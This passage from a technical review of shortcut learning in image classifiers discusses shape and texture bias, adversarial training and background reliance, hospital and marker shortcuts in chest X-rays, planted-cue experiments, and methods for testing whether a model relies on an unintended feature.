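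However, stylising an image both removes the texture cue and exposes the network to a much greater variety of surfaces, as other kinds of image augmentation do. Either effect could explain the robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*

They used 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18, and made several altered versions of the training images:

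- Edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings that keep the outlines and remove the texture.
- Stylised photographs, as in the 2019 experiment.
- Stylised edges, which are edge maps repainted in the styles of paintings.
- Blends, in which each pixel is the average of the stylised edges and the original photograph, so the natural texture returns.

They first trained each network on one altered version and then on that version together with the ordinary photographs. To measure reliance on shape, they cut pictures into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape but keeps most of the texture. They also used 400 pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, and counted how often the network chose the class that matched the shape.

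| Altered images used in training | Accuracy on shuffled pictures | Answers matching the shape, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 63 |
| Stylised photographs | 38.5% | 144 |
| Edge maps | 34.1% | 155 |

A network that relies on shape should do badly on the shuffled pictures, so by both measures, training with edge maps increased reliance on shape slightly more than training with stylised photographs did. If reliance on shape caused the robustness, the network trained with edge maps should have been at least as robust as the one trained with stylised photographs. But training with stylised photographs clearly improved performance on degraded images, and edge maps did not help consistently.

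The other versions fit the same pattern. Networks trained on stylised edges relied most on shape, but those trained on the blends were the most robust, even though restoring the natural texture greatly reduced their reliance on shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles improves robustness and that reliance on shape is only a by-product.

They also took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift its internal features. Retraining on stylised images considerably increased its reliance on shape, and retraining on degraded images considerably increased its robustness. The network had apparently already learned suitable features but gave them little weight. A network that performs poorly under noise may therefore still have learned robust features.

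The experiments cover only 20 classes and one small network, but they show that a model can have one of the two properties without the other. Even a firm link between shape and noise tolerance wouldn't show whether noise-tolerant models rely less on unintended features, because texture can be a core feature, as in the diseased tomato leaves, and an unintended feature, such as a fence behind a cow, can have a clear shape.

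### Why training against attacks can reward unintended features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can increase a network's reliance on unintended features. Several earlier papers had argued that networks are vulnerable to attacks because they rely on such features. If so, adversarial training should reduce that reliance. Moayeri et al. start their argument with a model simple enough to analyse exactly.

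The model predicts a number y as a weighted sum of normally distributed features x₁, x₂ and so on, with learned weights w. The true y is a weighted sum of the core features plus a small random error. The spurious features play no part in producing y, but they are correlated with the core features and so help predict y. An attacker may change the features by a total of up to ε, the attack budget. Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error after the worst change within that budget.

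The most an attacker can shift the prediction is ε‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is the size of the weights, measured in a way that depends on how the budget limits the attack. If the prediction was already wrong by e, the squared error becomes (|e| + ε‖w‖_q)². Averaging this over all inputs gives the paper's Theorem 1, which in expanded form is

L = r² + 1.60 ε r ‖w‖_q + ε²‖w‖_q²

Here L is the average squared error under attack, and r² is the average squared error without an attack. The number 1.60 is 2√(2/π). It appears because the average absolute value of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation.

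Without an attack, only r² remains, and it is smallest when the model uses the core features alone. The other two terms favour small weights. A model can make its weights smaller and still predict well by spreading them over several correlated features.

Suppose a core feature has three spurious copies that are always equal to it. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or ¼ on each of the four features. Both weightings give the same predictions on ordinary data, but the attacker may affect them differently.

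| What the budget limits | How to measure the weights | Core feature only | Spread over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of the summed squared changes (ℓ₂) | Square root of the sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.5 |
| The sum of the changes, ignoring sign (ℓ₁) | Largest weight, ignoring sign | 1 | 0.25 |
| The largest change to any one feature (ℓ∞) | Sum of the weights, ignoring sign | 1 | 1 |

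If a model uses only the core feature, an attacker under an ℓ₂ or ℓ₁ limit can put the entire allowed perturbation into that feature. A perturbation of the same size affects a model much less if it spreads its weights over four features. Spreading the weights doesn't help under an ℓ∞ limit, because the attacker can change every feature by ε at once.

The ℓ∞ result has an exception. If a spurious feature varies three times as much as the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the core feature. An attacker who can change each feature by ε can then shift the model's output only a third as much through the spurious feature as through the core feature, so relying on the spurious feature can reduce the attack's effect.

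### A small example with random noise

Real spurious features aren't perfect copies of core features, so using them adds error. Suppose one core feature and one spurious feature each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The true y is the core feature plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. One model has a weight of 1 on the core feature, and another has a weight of ½ on each feature. The table gives their average squared errors.

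| Condition | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| ℓ₂ attack with a budget of 1 | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each feature | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| No correlation between the features, no noise | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The model that uses both features does worse on ordinary data than the model that uses only the core feature, better under attack, and far worse once the correlation disappears. Giving the core feature a smaller weight doesn't fix this, because no model that uses only that feature can get the error under attack below about 0.92.

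Random noise also raises the error of the model with the spurious feature by less, 0.13 compared with 0.25 for the other model, because the noise on the two features partly cancels out. Someone who used a noise test to avoid spurious features would therefore choose the wrong model.

Noise augmentation has the same effect in this example. If the training data contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a weight of 0.58 on the core feature and 0.30 on the spurious one would give the smallest average error. These calculations apply the paper's model to random noise, which the paper's experiments on adversarial training didn't cover. They show that noise augmentation can create reliance on a spurious feature, but not how often this happens in image classifiers.

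### The five-feature experiment

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi calculated the best weights for a model with two core features and three spurious ones. Each spurious feature combines the hidden causes behind the core features with a random part of its own. A parameter η sets how strongly the hidden causes affect the spurious features. At η = 0.5, each spurious feature has a correlation of about 0.55 with each core feature.

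The researchers measured reliance as the spurious features' share of the summed squared weights. This share rose with the attack budget for ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, the model didn't rely on the spurious features until the researchers increased the scale of those features, and then reliance grew with both the scale and the budget.

As the ℓ₁ budget grows, the share levels off at the proportion of features that are spurious, because a model with a large budget does best with nearly equal weights. If three of a model's five features are spurious, the share would level off at 60%.

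The researchers then changed the correlations at random, as might happen when a model is used on data from a new source. Models trained to use all five features were consistently more vulnerable to this change than models restricted to the core features. In the ℓ∞ version of the test, the researchers made the spurious features three times as large.

The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, which is roughly true of an object and its background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi point out that the two can be entangled, for example when the colour of an image is the spurious feature. The theorem also describes the ideal result of adversarial training rather than what a network learns from a limited number of images.

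### Adversarially trained networks and backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested whether image classifiers behave in the same way. They compared twenty adversarially trained networks with ordinary versions of the same two architectures, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Each architecture had been trained on ImageNet against ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks, with five budgets for each type of attack. These attacks change pixel values. An ℓ₂ budget limits the overall size of the change, and an ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any one value.

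Two of their benchmarks change the background but not the object. ImageNet-9 sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. In one version, the new background comes from another picture in the same group, so a fish still appears in a setting typical of fish. In the other, the background comes from a random group. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Both contain pasted objects, so errors caused only by unnatural pasting should largely cancel out.

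Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ₂ attacks had a larger background gap than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks did. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ₂ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random groups, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

Waterbirds is a set of pictures made by pasting landbirds and waterbirds onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell the two types of bird apart. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. The researchers kept each network's internal layers fixed and trained a new final layer on the training pictures. All ten ℓ₂ networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks when the background didn't match.

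The results for ℓ₂ attacks are fairly strong, especially because the gaps in both benchmarks grew almost steadily with the attack budget. For ℓ∞ attacks, five or six out of ten is no more than chance would produce, so these counts alone don't show that training against such attacks increases reliance on backgrounds. This difference between ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks agrees with the theory. Tests on six other network designs gave similar results, and one wide ResNet-50 had a background gap 50% larger than its ordinary counterpart's. But some networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks had a smaller gap than ordinary ones, which the theory doesn't explain.

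### Photographs taken in people's homes

The third benchmark, ObjectNet, consists of real photographs that workers took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy (from 75.8% to 56.1% for the ResNet-50 at the largest ℓ₂ budget), so Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet.

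The ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary ones. On ImageNet-C, where noise, blur and digital effects degrade the object and the background together, the ratio was about the same for all the networks. The researchers conclude that adversarially trained networks do worse specifically when the usual correlations no longer hold.

This is probably the weakest of their three results. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the object itself, so a larger loss may not come from the background. The ratio may also fail to correct for low clean accuracy. If new photographs cut every network's odds of a right answer to a quarter of their original value, whatever features it used, a network with 75.8% accuracy would fall to 43.9% and keep 58% of its accuracy. One with 56.1% would fall to 24.2% and keep only 43%. A better comparison would use ordinary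 networks with equally low clean accuracy, such as AlexNet at 56.5%.

The ImageNet-C result also depends on how one measures tolerance. If every network kept half its clean accuracy, the ordinary ResNet-50 would lose 37.9 points and the adversarially trained one, which has the larger background gap, would lose 28.1. The adversarially trained network would look more robust in points lost, but both would lose the same share of their clean accuracy. Ford and colleagues give clearer evidence that adversarial training can help with noise, since it raised the noise level their CIFAR-10 network could tolerate.

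### The same result from tests with noise

Earlier results from the region noise test suggested this effect. In the RIVAL10 study by Moayeri and colleagues, adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) of any group, meaning that background noise harmed them more, relative to foreground noise, than it harmed other groups. Singla and colleagues found that adversarial training also lowered relative core sensitivity (RCS) in ResNets, from 0.44 to 0.38.

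These results alone would be weak evidence against the noise test, because they use noise to measure reliance. But ImageNet-9, Waterbirds and ObjectNet don't add noise, so the conclusion doesn't depend on measuring reliance that way. The RIVAL10 study also tested images with grey backgrounds instead of random noise, and adversarially trained ResNets were among the networks that lost the most accuracy on them.

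The two kinds of test disagree on some details. The RIVAL10 study found that the attack budget used in training made little difference to RFS, whereas Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found that both RFS and RCS fell as the ℓ₂ budget rose. With ℓ∞ training, RFS fell but RCS did not. They suggest this difference depends on the scale of the background features. RIVAL10 has ten classes with very different backgrounds, so only a large change makes one background resemble another. Among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a smaller change may be enough, which would make the background less useful against an ℓ∞ attack. This explanation fits their theory, but they didn't measure the scales.

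### A planted shortcut that improves robustness

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi also tested whether adding a shortcut could make an ordinary network more robust. They raised every pixel's red value by 0.25 in most CIFAR-10 pictures from five of the ten classes, and did the same with green in most pictures from the other five. The remaining pictures got the opposite colour. They varied how often the colour matched the class, up to 19 pictures in 20, and trained a ResNet-18 on each version of the dataset without attacks.

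The stronger the correlation, the better the network did under attack on test pictures with the same colours. Clean accuracy also rose, but the improvement under attack was up to four times as large. Brightening or darkening the pictures instead of colouring them gave similar results.

The strength of the colour cue explains this. Ignoring clipping, a reddened and a greened copy of the same picture differ by 0.25 in two colour values at each of 1,024 pixels, which gives a strength of 0.25 × √2,048 = 11.3. A small attack can't reverse a difference that large, and Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 wouldn't hide it, because the cue has a d′ of 113 at that noise level. The colour only narrows the choice to five classes, but that is valuable under attack.

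The advantage exists only while the test pictures keep the same colours. The researchers describe this example as contrived, but they found a similar effect with backgrounds. Networks were more accurate when trained and tested on the ImageNet-9 version with matching backgrounds than on the one with random backgrounds, and the difference was nearly always larger under attack. These results are consistent with the finding that some fragile features make networks vulnerable. A network that replaces a fragile unintended feature with a strong one may become more robust without relying less on unintended features.

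### From artificial noise to real changes

The link between noise tolerance and performance on new photographs has also been weaker than many researchers hoped. In 2020, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* compared 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. Some conditions altered existing images, for example with noise, blur or attacks. Others used unaltered photographs collected in a different way, including ObjectNet and a new version of the ImageNet test set.

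The study separated robustness from general accuracy. It fitted a curve β that predicts an ordinary network's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the standard test set. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds this prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on standard test set)

Noise might lower one network's accuracy from 90% to 76% and another's from 80% to 75%. The first network may end slightly higher only because it started higher, in which case it isn't more robust.

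Robustness to artificial changes was at most weakly related to robustness on unaltered photographs, where most training methods designed to improve robustness gave no benefit. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets. Even with this training, the more accurate networks had an effective robustness of at most 1 to 2 points on the new ImageNet-style test sets, and that of a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was slightly negative.

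Adversarially trained networks did better on one natural test, which scored networks on their worst error among neighbouring frames of a video. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. The slight differences between neighbouring frames resemble the small changes used in adversarial training. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate to begin with, and their accuracy on the first collection was still 8.5 points below that of the ordinary network.

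This is indirect evidence about shortcuts, because a network can fail on new photographs for other reasons, such as unusual viewpoints. The study is from 2020, before vision transformers became common, but it does show that results under noise poorly predicted performance in the situations where shortcuts usually cause trouble.

In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call a network's internal feature robust if its value changes little when they degrade the image, relative to how much the image changes. In a ResNet-18, the share of robust features fell from early layers to later ones, under both Gaussian noise and fog.

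They then divided the filters in the network's first stage into a more stable half and a less stable half, switched off one half, and retrained a final layer on clean images. Networks that kept the stable half lost less accuracy on degraded images. The experiment is useful because it changes the features directly, and it supports the claim that stable early features help a network tolerate noise.

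Yang and colleagues turned this into a training method. Early in training, they select the most stable filters and replace the others with altered copies of them, made for example by flipping the filters or shuffling their channels. For a ResNet-50, the method lowered the error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4 but lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%.

The gains were smaller in real bad weather. The researchers applied the method to six networks that label every part of a street scene. With artificial degradations, the score for how well the predicted regions matched the true ones rose by about 4 points on average. On real scenes with fog, rain, snow or darkness, it rose by less than 1 point, and two networks got slightly worse.

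Yang and colleagues say that their definition of a robust feature doesn't depend on how the feature affects predictions. The definition also doesn't separate core features from unintended ones, so selecting stable filters could strengthen a coarse shortcut as easily as a core feature. Comparing the background gap on ImageNet-9 with and without the method would show whether this happens.

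## Tests that change the suspected feature directly

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a feature is to change only that feature. This takes more work than adding noise, because the experimenter must already suspect a particular feature and have a way to edit it. The best-documented examples come from chest X-rays, where researchers found shortcuts that a noise test would probably have missed.

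### Name the suspected feature

Differences between data sources are a good first feature to test. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in an Indiana network. A classifier trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH could therefore do well just by recognising the hospital.

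To test whether the X-rays show which hospital they came from, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. They then divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, as were the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side.

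Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted brightness, so air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images, which is an easy check that anyone can do first.

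DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Many early COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers recreated this setup with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH.

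They identified the suspected features with heat maps and with a pair of networks that redraw a negative X-ray to look positive, or the reverse. The networks changed the lungs, as they should, but often also changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders. Averaging all the X-rays from each source showed the same differences in markers and borders.

Networks can also detect one particular kind of shortcut in a dataset, which tests the data rather than a model trained on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* certifies such detectors before applying them to real collections. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The free tools in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* likewise check images before training.

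### Change it and nothing else

The experimenter can remove the suspected feature, add it to images where it doesn't belong, or swap it for the version that goes with another class. Swapping is usually the best choice because it gives the model evidence for the wrong class. Removing the feature may not change the prediction if other features point to the same class.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray, leaving the lungs unchanged. In their published example, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one (changes of −5.63 and +13.85 in the natural log of the odds).

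Pasting anything into an image can disturb a network, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. They calculated the p-value as

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number that had a larger effect than the marker swap. For the positive image, no random swap did, so p was 1/1,001. For the negative image, p was 0.005, which means that four did.

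The position of the shoulders was another suspected feature, because they tended to be at the upper edge of the image in positive X-rays and slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners multiplied its predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700, again with p = 0.005.

A large shift in log odds doesn't always change the diagnosis, so the experimenter should also count changed predictions over the whole test set. If swapping the markers changes 90 of 500 predictions and swapping random patches changes 10, the markers account for roughly 80 changes, or 16% of the images. If 85 of the 90 changes are towards the diagnosis that usually goes with the new marker, the model is almost certainly using the marker.

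Some features are much harder to isolate than a marker, which has clear edges. Changing the sharpness of an X-ray, for example, also changes how the disease looks. In such cases, the experimenter should make the same edit in both directions and check that a person can still make the diagnosis.

### Test where the feature no longer predicts the label

The next step is to test the model on data in which the suspected feature no longer goes with the label. Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 do this for backgrounds. For a hospital cue, the obvious choice is data from another hospital. Zech and colleagues' results also suggest a check that requires no new data.

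They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for the network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
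| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the combined test set than on either part alone. Within one hospital, the hospital cue is the same for every patient, so it can't help rank them. On the combined set, a rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861. Any developer with data from several sources can make this comparison by scoring each source separately.

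Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue. They trained a separate network on each of five groups of 20,000 patients. In every group, half the patients came from each hospital, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
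| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on new images from the same two hospitals, but its performance in Indiana didn't improve and may have got worse. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia (the 95% interval for the last figure runs from 0.55 to 0.73). Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that the network relied on the hospital, because the groups were designed to differ only in where the pneumonia cases came from.

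The COVID-19 networks lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks also showed it, as did networks tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Collecting both positive and negative X-rays from one region of Spain didn't prevent it either.

However, good results at another hospital don't rule out a shortcut. The difference in patient position also existed in the Spanish data, so a network could keep using it there. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is related to the disease in both places, a model can use it and pass the external test. It is therefore best to combine external tests with direct changes to the feature.

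### Whether noise could have found the X-ray shortcuts

The side markers would still be easy to detect in a normal noise test. Suppose a metal token covers 12 × 12 pixels of a 224 × 224 image and is 0.5 brighter than its surroundings. Its strength is 0.5 × 12 = 6, so its d′ is 60 at σ = 0.1 and about 16 at σ = 0.38, the strongest noise level in ImageNet-C. Inverted brightness affects the entire image and would be even easier to detect.

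A network that could still recognise the hospital in noisy images would keep much of its advantage on the combined test set, and its accuracy might fall very little. The region noise test would also work poorly on these images, because most regions alone are enough to identify the hospital.

Noise might have hidden some of the subtler differences between hospitals that Zech and colleagues mention, such as those from image processing or compression. A network that relied only on those differences could have failed the noise test. But the drop in accuracy wouldn't have identified the hospital as the cause, whereas scoring each hospital separately exposed the problem at once.

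### A cue that survives noise, blurring and filtering

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, studied patients' self-reported race, a feature that may be impossible to remove from medical images. They trained networks to predict race from the images, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. On X-rays, AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and the networks trained on chest X-rays also worked on images from other institutions.

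The researchers then degraded chest X-rays in several ways. The AUC for predicting race fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 on noisy images, which therefore still contained a good deal of information about race. It fell to between 0.64 and 0.72 on blurred images. It stayed above 0.95 at resolutions of 160 × 160 pixels or more, and was still better than chance at 4 × 4.

They also trained networks on images that contained only part of the frequency range. A low-pass filter keeps coarse shapes, and a high-pass filter keeps fine detail. Each filter's diameter sets the boundary between low and high frequencies, so a larger diameter means that more frequencies are treated as low.

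With low-pass filtering, performance stayed high down to a diameter of about 10, which severely blurred the images. With high-pass filtering, it stayed high up to a diameter of 100, at which point the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the images were X-rays. Coarse or fine detail alone was therefore enough to predict race.

The information about race wasn't confined to one part of the body. In most cases, a network given only one ninth of the image did almost as well as one given all of it. Covering the areas that the heat maps marked as important lowered AUC, but not below 0.67. Body-mass index, breast density and diagnosis each predicted race far worse than the images did.

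These results show that race is readable from the images, but not that a network trained to diagnose disease uses it. This is hard to test, because an experimenter can't change a feature that nobody has located. Gichoya and colleagues recommend checking a model's performance separately by race, sex and age. This can reveal unequal error rates, but not which features in the images cause them.

### Plant a shortcut and see whether the test finds it

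An experimenter who still wants to use noise can test how well it detects shortcuts by deliberately adding one to the images. The experimenter then knows whether the classifier relies on that shortcut, as was the case with the single pixels that Malhotra and colleagues inserted.

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) put a 4 × 4 pixel white square in every training image, in a different place for each class. They used four small-image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10. They trained a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a simple fully connected network on each dataset, then tested them on images with and without the square.

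All the networks were almost perfect on test images with the square and much worse without it. The gap was smallest for the convolutional networks and largest for the transformers. Higher learning rates, which make a network change more at each training step, increased the gap.

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) published a short follow-up under the same title that added a shortcut based on the brightness of one region. They also tested transformers without positional encodings, the numbers that tell a transformer where each patch of an image belongs. According to the results section, these transformers relied on the square much less than ordinary transformers did and were close to the convolutional networks. The paper's summary gives nearly the opposite result, so this comparison needs repeating.

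Neither paper includes a noise test of the planted models, although one would have taken little extra work. The square would be easy to detect in noise. On a black background, its strength is √16 = 4, which gives a d′ of 40 at σ = 0.1 and more than 10 at σ = 0.38. But these networks were trained on images without noise, so only a measurement would show how much accuracy they would lose.

To calibrate the noise test, the experimenter needs networks with and without the shortcut:

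1. Choose a planted cue similar in size, contrast and position to the suspected one.
2. Train several networks on images in which the cue matches the label. Train the same number on images in which it appears at random, so that both sets of images look alike.
3. Swap the cue in test images to confirm that the first group of networks relies on it and the second doesn't.
4. Decide what counts as a pass, such as a drop of less than 5 points at σ = 0.1.
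5. Run the noise test on all the networks and count the passes. The test images for the first group should contain the cue in its usual place, as a real test set would.

Oladipo and Pentsos's experiment in *Shortcut Vulnerability in Medical CNN Architectures* is a suitable starting point for medical images. They train five kinds of convolutional network on children's chest X-rays, with and without artificial cues.

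### What a pass is worth

Suppose 80% of the networks with the shortcut pass the noise test, and so do 90% of those without it. Before testing a new network, the experimenter thinks it has a 50% chance of using such a shortcut. If it passes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40 / 0.85 = 47%

The pass lowers the probability by only three points because passing is common in both groups. The table compares this test with two other invented tests, each starting from a probability of 50%.

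| Shortcut models that pass | Clean models that pass | Probability of a shortcut after a pass | Probability of a shortcut after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 47% | 67% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |

In the first row, a fail is more informative than a pass, because shortcut models fail twice as often as clean ones. In the last row, a pass makes a shortcut more likely. This could happen when the shortcut is large and bright and the core feature is faint, as with the patch and the fracture in the earlier X-ray example.

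Ten networks of each kind are enough to recognise a test as good as the one in the second row, but too few to measure a small difference in pass rates. If 8 of 10 shortcut models pass, the 95% interval for the true pass rate runs from 44% to 97%. Reliably telling 80% from 90% would take about 200 networks of each kind, but a test with such similar pass rates would be of little use.

The result applies only to shortcuts similar to the planted one. For example, a noise test might catch every network that relies on a single pixel but none that rely on a white square. Planting several kinds of shortcut, such as a faint texture, a small bright mark and a shift in colour, gives a better idea of which kinds the test can detect.

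### Suppress one kind of information at a time

Sometimes the suspected feature is a kind of information, such as texture, rather than a particular object or mark. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppress shape, texture or colour separately and measure how much accuracy remains.

Burgert and colleagues propose this as an alternative to the 2019 experiment by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, which combined one object's shape with another's texture and recorded which one determined the answer. They object that a network may classify such a picture by its more prominent cue without needing that cue in ordinary pictures. The texture also carried colours and parts of outlines, and it covered the background, a problem that Wolff and Wolff had noticed too. The human results may also have been skewed, because people answered by clicking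 on icons that showed the outlines of objects.

The new experiment used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. The researchers disrupted the overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. They also used a 6 × 6 grid, which disrupted the shapes of parts as well. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second.

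The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
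| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. The 6 × 6 result is good evidence that texture alone is not enough for these networks. Shuffling leaves the texture within each piece intact, yet the ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 28% of its accuracy.

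It is harder to say how much more the networks rely on shape than on texture, because the two changes weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measures, at nearly the same settings, the filter left about half the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy further, but it would also have damaged the shapes.

Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from unfamiliar input, as in a noise test. The researchers acknowledge this and add that modern training sometimes includes similar alterations, such as blanking out squares, which could explain some of the second ResNet-50's improvement.

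The results varied by subject for ResNet-50s trained on other kinds of images. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which is often a core feature there because it helps to distinguish a field from a residential area. Suppressing texture or colour can show that a network needs it, but not whether that texture or colour belongs to the object.

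### Search for shortcuts that nobody can name

All these tests require at least a rough idea of which unintended feature the network may rely on. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) offers a method for cases where nobody has one. It searches for features that a network's confident mistakes share with its correct answers. For example, if the network labels both cows on grass and some camels on grass "cow", the shared feature may be the grass.

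The method works on the list of numbers, v, that the network's last internal layer passes to the final layer for each image.

1. Collect labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. Within each class, separate those it handles well from those it handles badly, and keep the most confident predictions from each half.
2. For each label, gather the images that the network correctly gives that label and the images from other classes that it wrongly gives the same label.
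3. Find a small number of directions, K, that these images share. If the directions are the columns of a matrix A, the part of v that lies along them is s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv. The method adjusts A until the final layer gives the same label from s alone, while keeping s as close to v as possible.
4. Retrain the final layer so that it classifies well from v but badly from s.

Zheng and colleagues judged the result by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the network does worst, such as waterbirds on land. The method didn't use group labels.

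| Task | Unintended feature | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 80.3%, 90.8% | 93.3%, 95.0% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 45.6%, 83.4% | 95.2%, 91.4% |
| CheXpert: chest X-ray with or without a finding | Race and gender | 22.0%, 75.0% | 90.8%, 79.0% |

These are large improvements, but they don't prove that the method found the shortcuts. A simpler method that retrained the final layer on the same held-out images reached 90.3%, 72.2% and 72.7% in the worst groups. Most of the gain on Waterbirds and CheXpert may therefore come from retraining on new images. On CheXpert, the researchers also tried random directions instead of the learned ones, and these helped too.

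The directions are unlabeled, and some may represent core features. For example, a network might confuse cows and camels because both have four legs, not because of the grass. An experimenter could look at the images with the largest values along each direction, guess what they share, and test the guess by changing that feature.

The method also depends on which images are used in the first step. If every cow in them stands on grass and no other animal does, a network that relies on grass makes no mistakes for the method to learn from. On Waterbirds, using the original training images gave little improvement because the network already classified most of them correctly.

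### Match the test to the question

The costs in this table assume that the experimenter already has a trained model and a labelled test set.

| Question | Test | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model rely on this particular feature? | Swap, remove or insert the feature, with random edits as a control | Editing the test images | Features that nobody suspects or can isolate |
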